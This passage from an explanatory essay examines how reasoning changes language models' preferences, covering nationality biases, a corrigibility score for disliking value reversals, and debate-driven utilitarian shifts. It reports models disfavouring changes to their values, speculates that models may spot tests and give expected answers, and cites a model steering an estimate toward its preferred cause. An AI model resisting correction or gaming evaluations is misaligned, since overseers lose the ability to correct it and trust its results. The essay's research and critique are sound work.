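The last column assumes a variance of 1 for every outcome. Only the model in the bottom row has become more impartial. Researchers could tell the two apart by offering equal numbers of people from each group, so that the numbers can't affect the choice. More random answers alone wouldn't explain a lower rate, because a uniform increase in noise would shrink the gap and the slope in the same proportion.

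Better figures exist for a less serious question, how far a model ranks the Global North above the Global South. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* measured this gap for Llama 3.3 70B in subjective comparisons of countries. A gap of 0 means neither group ranks higher overall, and 7.5 means every Northern country ranks above every Southern one.

| Setting | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
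| Plain question | 3.35 | 2.68 |
| Writing a video blog script | 2.38 | 0.67 |

Reasoning reduced the lean in both settings. When the question was which country has the higher life expectancy, the gap was 7.5 with or without reasoning, so the model wasn't just choosing countries at random. But the instructions differed between the two versions, and some of the reduction may come from the less consistent choices.

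Other preferences don't all move towards equality. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning strengthened models' preferences between people of different genders. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the political exaggeration that training had produced.

Reasoning can also change preferences unrelated to fairness. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether to accept payments of between €0.10 and €1,000 for an inconvenience to the user, such as lost time. Reasoning consistently lowered the price the models put on the inconvenience. It also made the choices of GPT-4o and Claude change more gradually as the payment rose. Whether the lower prices are better depends on what users would accept.

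### Why might reasoning favour equality?

If the exchange rates do move towards 1 because models stop favouring one nationality, the most encouraging explanation is that the models already have a principle of equal regard and reasoning lets them apply it. Mazeika compared answers given without and with reasoning to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slower deliberation. Similarly, a person who notices they have made a snap judgment about a foreigner may correct it.

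Another possibility is that the models are repeating what assistants learn to say in training, that all human lives have equal worth. A model that can write before it chooses can say this first, and picking a side because of nationality would then contradict its own text. It would choose impartially only to stay consistent with what it had written.

The models may also recognise the question as a test, because it has much less detail than a real request. They might then give the answer they expect the researchers to want.

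These explanations can overlap, and people also come to hold principles that they first learned as the polite thing to say. But the explanations lead to different predictions when equality isn't the obvious topic. Patient records that differ only in nationality would be a good test here too, if the model saw one record per conversation and reasoned before rating how urgent the case was. If the model has a considered principle, its ratings should be the same for every nationality. If it relies on the public answer, the ratings might differ, because nothing in a single record prompts it to mention equality. The researchers could check for test recognition by varying how artificial the records look and seeing whether the bias returns as they become more realistic.

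More reasoning can also help a model reach the answer it prefers. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept revising its estimate of how many spots a giraffe has until the estimate favored a good cause.

The answers a model gives without reasoning still matter even if reasoning corrects them, because a company may turn reasoning off to save time or money. It may do this even in urgent work such as triage, where a bias would do the most harm.

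### Do models object to having their preferences reversed?

A model's attitude to changes in its values could affect where reflection leads. Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, including changes to its goals. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this attitude in the fitted utilities. They took pairs of outcomes, noted which one a model preferred, and described a future in which its preference had flipped. The severity of the reversal was the difference between the two utilities:

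severity = |U(o₁) − U(o₂)|

A reversal would be mild if the model came to prefer a coffee mug to a kayak, and severe if it came to prefer the mug to a fall in global poverty. The researchers then added these reversals to the list of outcomes and fitted the utilities again. The corrigibility score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and its utility. A negative score means the model tends to rank severe reversals below mild ones.

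Scores fell as MMLU accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.64. The researchers conclude that larger models are less willing to accept substantial changes to their values, but say the results don't show that current models actively resist them.

The score is a poor measure even of the attitude, because it ignores how much a model likes or dislikes reversals overall. Here are two invented models:

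| Severity of the reversal | Its utility for model P | Its utility for model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Corrigibility score | −1 | 0 |

Model P ranks all three reversals fairly high, and model Q ranks them near the bottom. Yet P gets the lowest possible score and Q looks more corrigible.

A low score is also what we would expect from any coherent agent that thinks ahead. Suppose an agent expects to face a choice between o₁ and o₂ with probability p. If its preference flips, it will choose the outcome it now considers worse, so by its present values the reversal costs it

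expected loss = p × severity

If p is the same for every pair, the loss rises in a straight line with severity and the score is −1, even for an agent with excellent values. We hope a model would dislike the prospect of preferring a coffee mug to a fall in global poverty. A weaker model might score near zero because it misreads the complicated description of a reversal or answers at random, so some of the trend may reflect differences in comprehension.

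Finally, disliking a change is different from resisting it. An employee may think a new policy is a mistake and still carry it out because they think sabotage would be worse. The reversal questions don't say who changes the model's values or why, and they offer no way to prevent the change. In one of the outcomes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the model stops an attempt to significantly modify its values. This is closer to resistance, but a model's choice of that outcome is still only a stated preference. To measure resistance, researchers would have to give a model a task in which it could interfere with its own retraining and see whether it did.

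### What happens when models debate moral questions?

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas. After six rounds, the groups were more willing than a single model to break moral norms to increase overall welfare, even when this meant harming a minority, a shift the paper calls a utilitarian boost. Human raters checked the responses, so the shift probably didn't come from incoherent text or from ratings that didn't match the arguments.

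Human groups can also become more utilitarian when they deliberate, but the factors that predict the shift in people didn't explain it in the models. The discussion may have brought out a principle that the model already held. Alternatively, arguments about numbers may have prevailed because they are easy to state and repeat, and because each copy is more likely to accept them when the others agree. For a fair comparison, a single model could reason alone for as long as the group talks. If it shifted just as far, the shift would come from extra thinking rather than agreement among copies.

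More capable models also make more utilitarian decisions when they don't debate. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) asked models either to reason before deciding or to decide and then give their reasons. In both cases, models with higher MMLU scores made decisions that scored higher for utility, so the trend doesn't depend on reasoning first. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists also recognise duties that hold whatever the results. The utility scores had no strong correlation with how consequentialist the models' stated reasons were. A model that writes about duties may still decide by the number of lives saved, so its arguments alone are a poor guide to how reflection is changing its preferences.

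Debates like these change only the current conversation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's parameters by training Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Six simulated citizens voted separately on each question, without deliberating, and the model learned to match the split in their votes. The training didn't involve any reflection by the model either.

Developers could use the same method to make the effects of a model's reflection last. They could let the model reason about thousands of comparisons, train it on its final choices, and then ask it new questions that it must answer with a single letter. If the exchange rates stayed close to 1, the model's quick preferences would have moved towards its considered ones.

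Repeatedly training a model on its own conclusions could shift its preferences further than any one round of reasoning would. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of opinions favoured the majority opinion more strongly than their training examples did. If the same happens with a model's own conclusions, a slight utilitarian shift could grow with each round, even if the arguments for it never improved.

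### What if equal worth conflicts with an unequal ranking?

Suppose a model says that all lives count equally but values one Nigerian life as highly as two American lives, roughly the rate Nostalgebraist found for GPT-4o with the clearer wording. It can save either ten Nigerians or eleven Americans. Equality favours the eleven Americans. According to the ranking, ten Nigerians are worth twenty Americans, so the model should save the Nigerians. If it notices the conflict, it could settle it in at least four ways:

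| Rule the model adopts | Only nationality is known | The Nigerians are rich and the Americans poor | The Nigerians have 40 years left and the Americans 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | Americans | Americans | Americans |
| The poor come first | Nigerians | Americans | Nigerians |
| Save the most years of life | Americans | Americans | Nigerians |
| Equality, plus a quarter of the old preference | Nigerians | Nigerians | Nigerians |

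The table assumes that people have the same number of years left to live unless otherwise noted, that the model treats Nigerians as poorer unless told otherwise, and that under the second rule, poverty outweighs one extra life.

Reflection may lead a model to value lives equally instead of ranking them by nationality. Equality is a simple, widely accepted principle that developers want models to endorse, and hardly anyone defends the ranking. GPT-4o already chose "No preference" when that option was available. A model that made this change would be using a general principle to correct a bias, as people do when they extend rights they already believe in to a group they had excluded. But the ranking might return when nothing prompts the model to apply the principle.

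The model could instead keep the ranking and find a principle that justifies it. GPT-4o's order of countries runs almost exactly from poor to rich, so the obvious principle is that the poor come first. Many philosophers think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, so this isn't necessarily a rationalization. In the second case in the table, a model that sincerely held this principle would switch to the poor Americans, while one that was defending its old preference would look for another reason to save the Nigerians. A bias that affected only questions about terminal illness could also spread to advice about jobs, loans or housing once it became a principle.

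In the third row, a single aim, years of life, displaces both commitments, and the model treats equality and nationality as rough guides at best. This worries safety researchers because the same aim could also displace respect for consent or honesty, as in Ngo's example of the utilitarian who starts lying when it is useful. The groups of models that became more utilitarian moved in this direction, but only their judgments about dilemmas shifted, and there is no sign that they gave up their other values. Such a sweeping change would reverse many strong preferences at once, so it would be less likely if models do disfavor severe reversals, as the corrigibility scores suggest.

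Finally, the model may keep both commitments. If it gives the old preference a quarter of its former weight, one Nigerian life is worth 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, American lives. Ten Nigerians then count as about twelve Americans, so the model saves them over eleven Americans but not over fifteen. Its choices need not contain cycles. The model might also settle the conflict differently in each setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that the task changes how models reason as well as what they choose. Models committed to a winner about halfway through their reasoning when writing a news article, but only in the final third when answering the plain question or writing a video blog script.

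Lasting plurality seems the most likely of these outcomes for current models. Their choices still depended on the setting after they had reasoned, and they rarely have to reconcile their conclusions across conversations. That could change if developers give models lasting memories or train them on their own considered judgments. Equality would then have an advantage in conflicts as obvious as this one, because models state that commitment most readily and developers are most likely to reward it. This advantage would be smaller where the bias is harder to see, such as when a model chooses between two loan applicants whose nationalities it can only guess.
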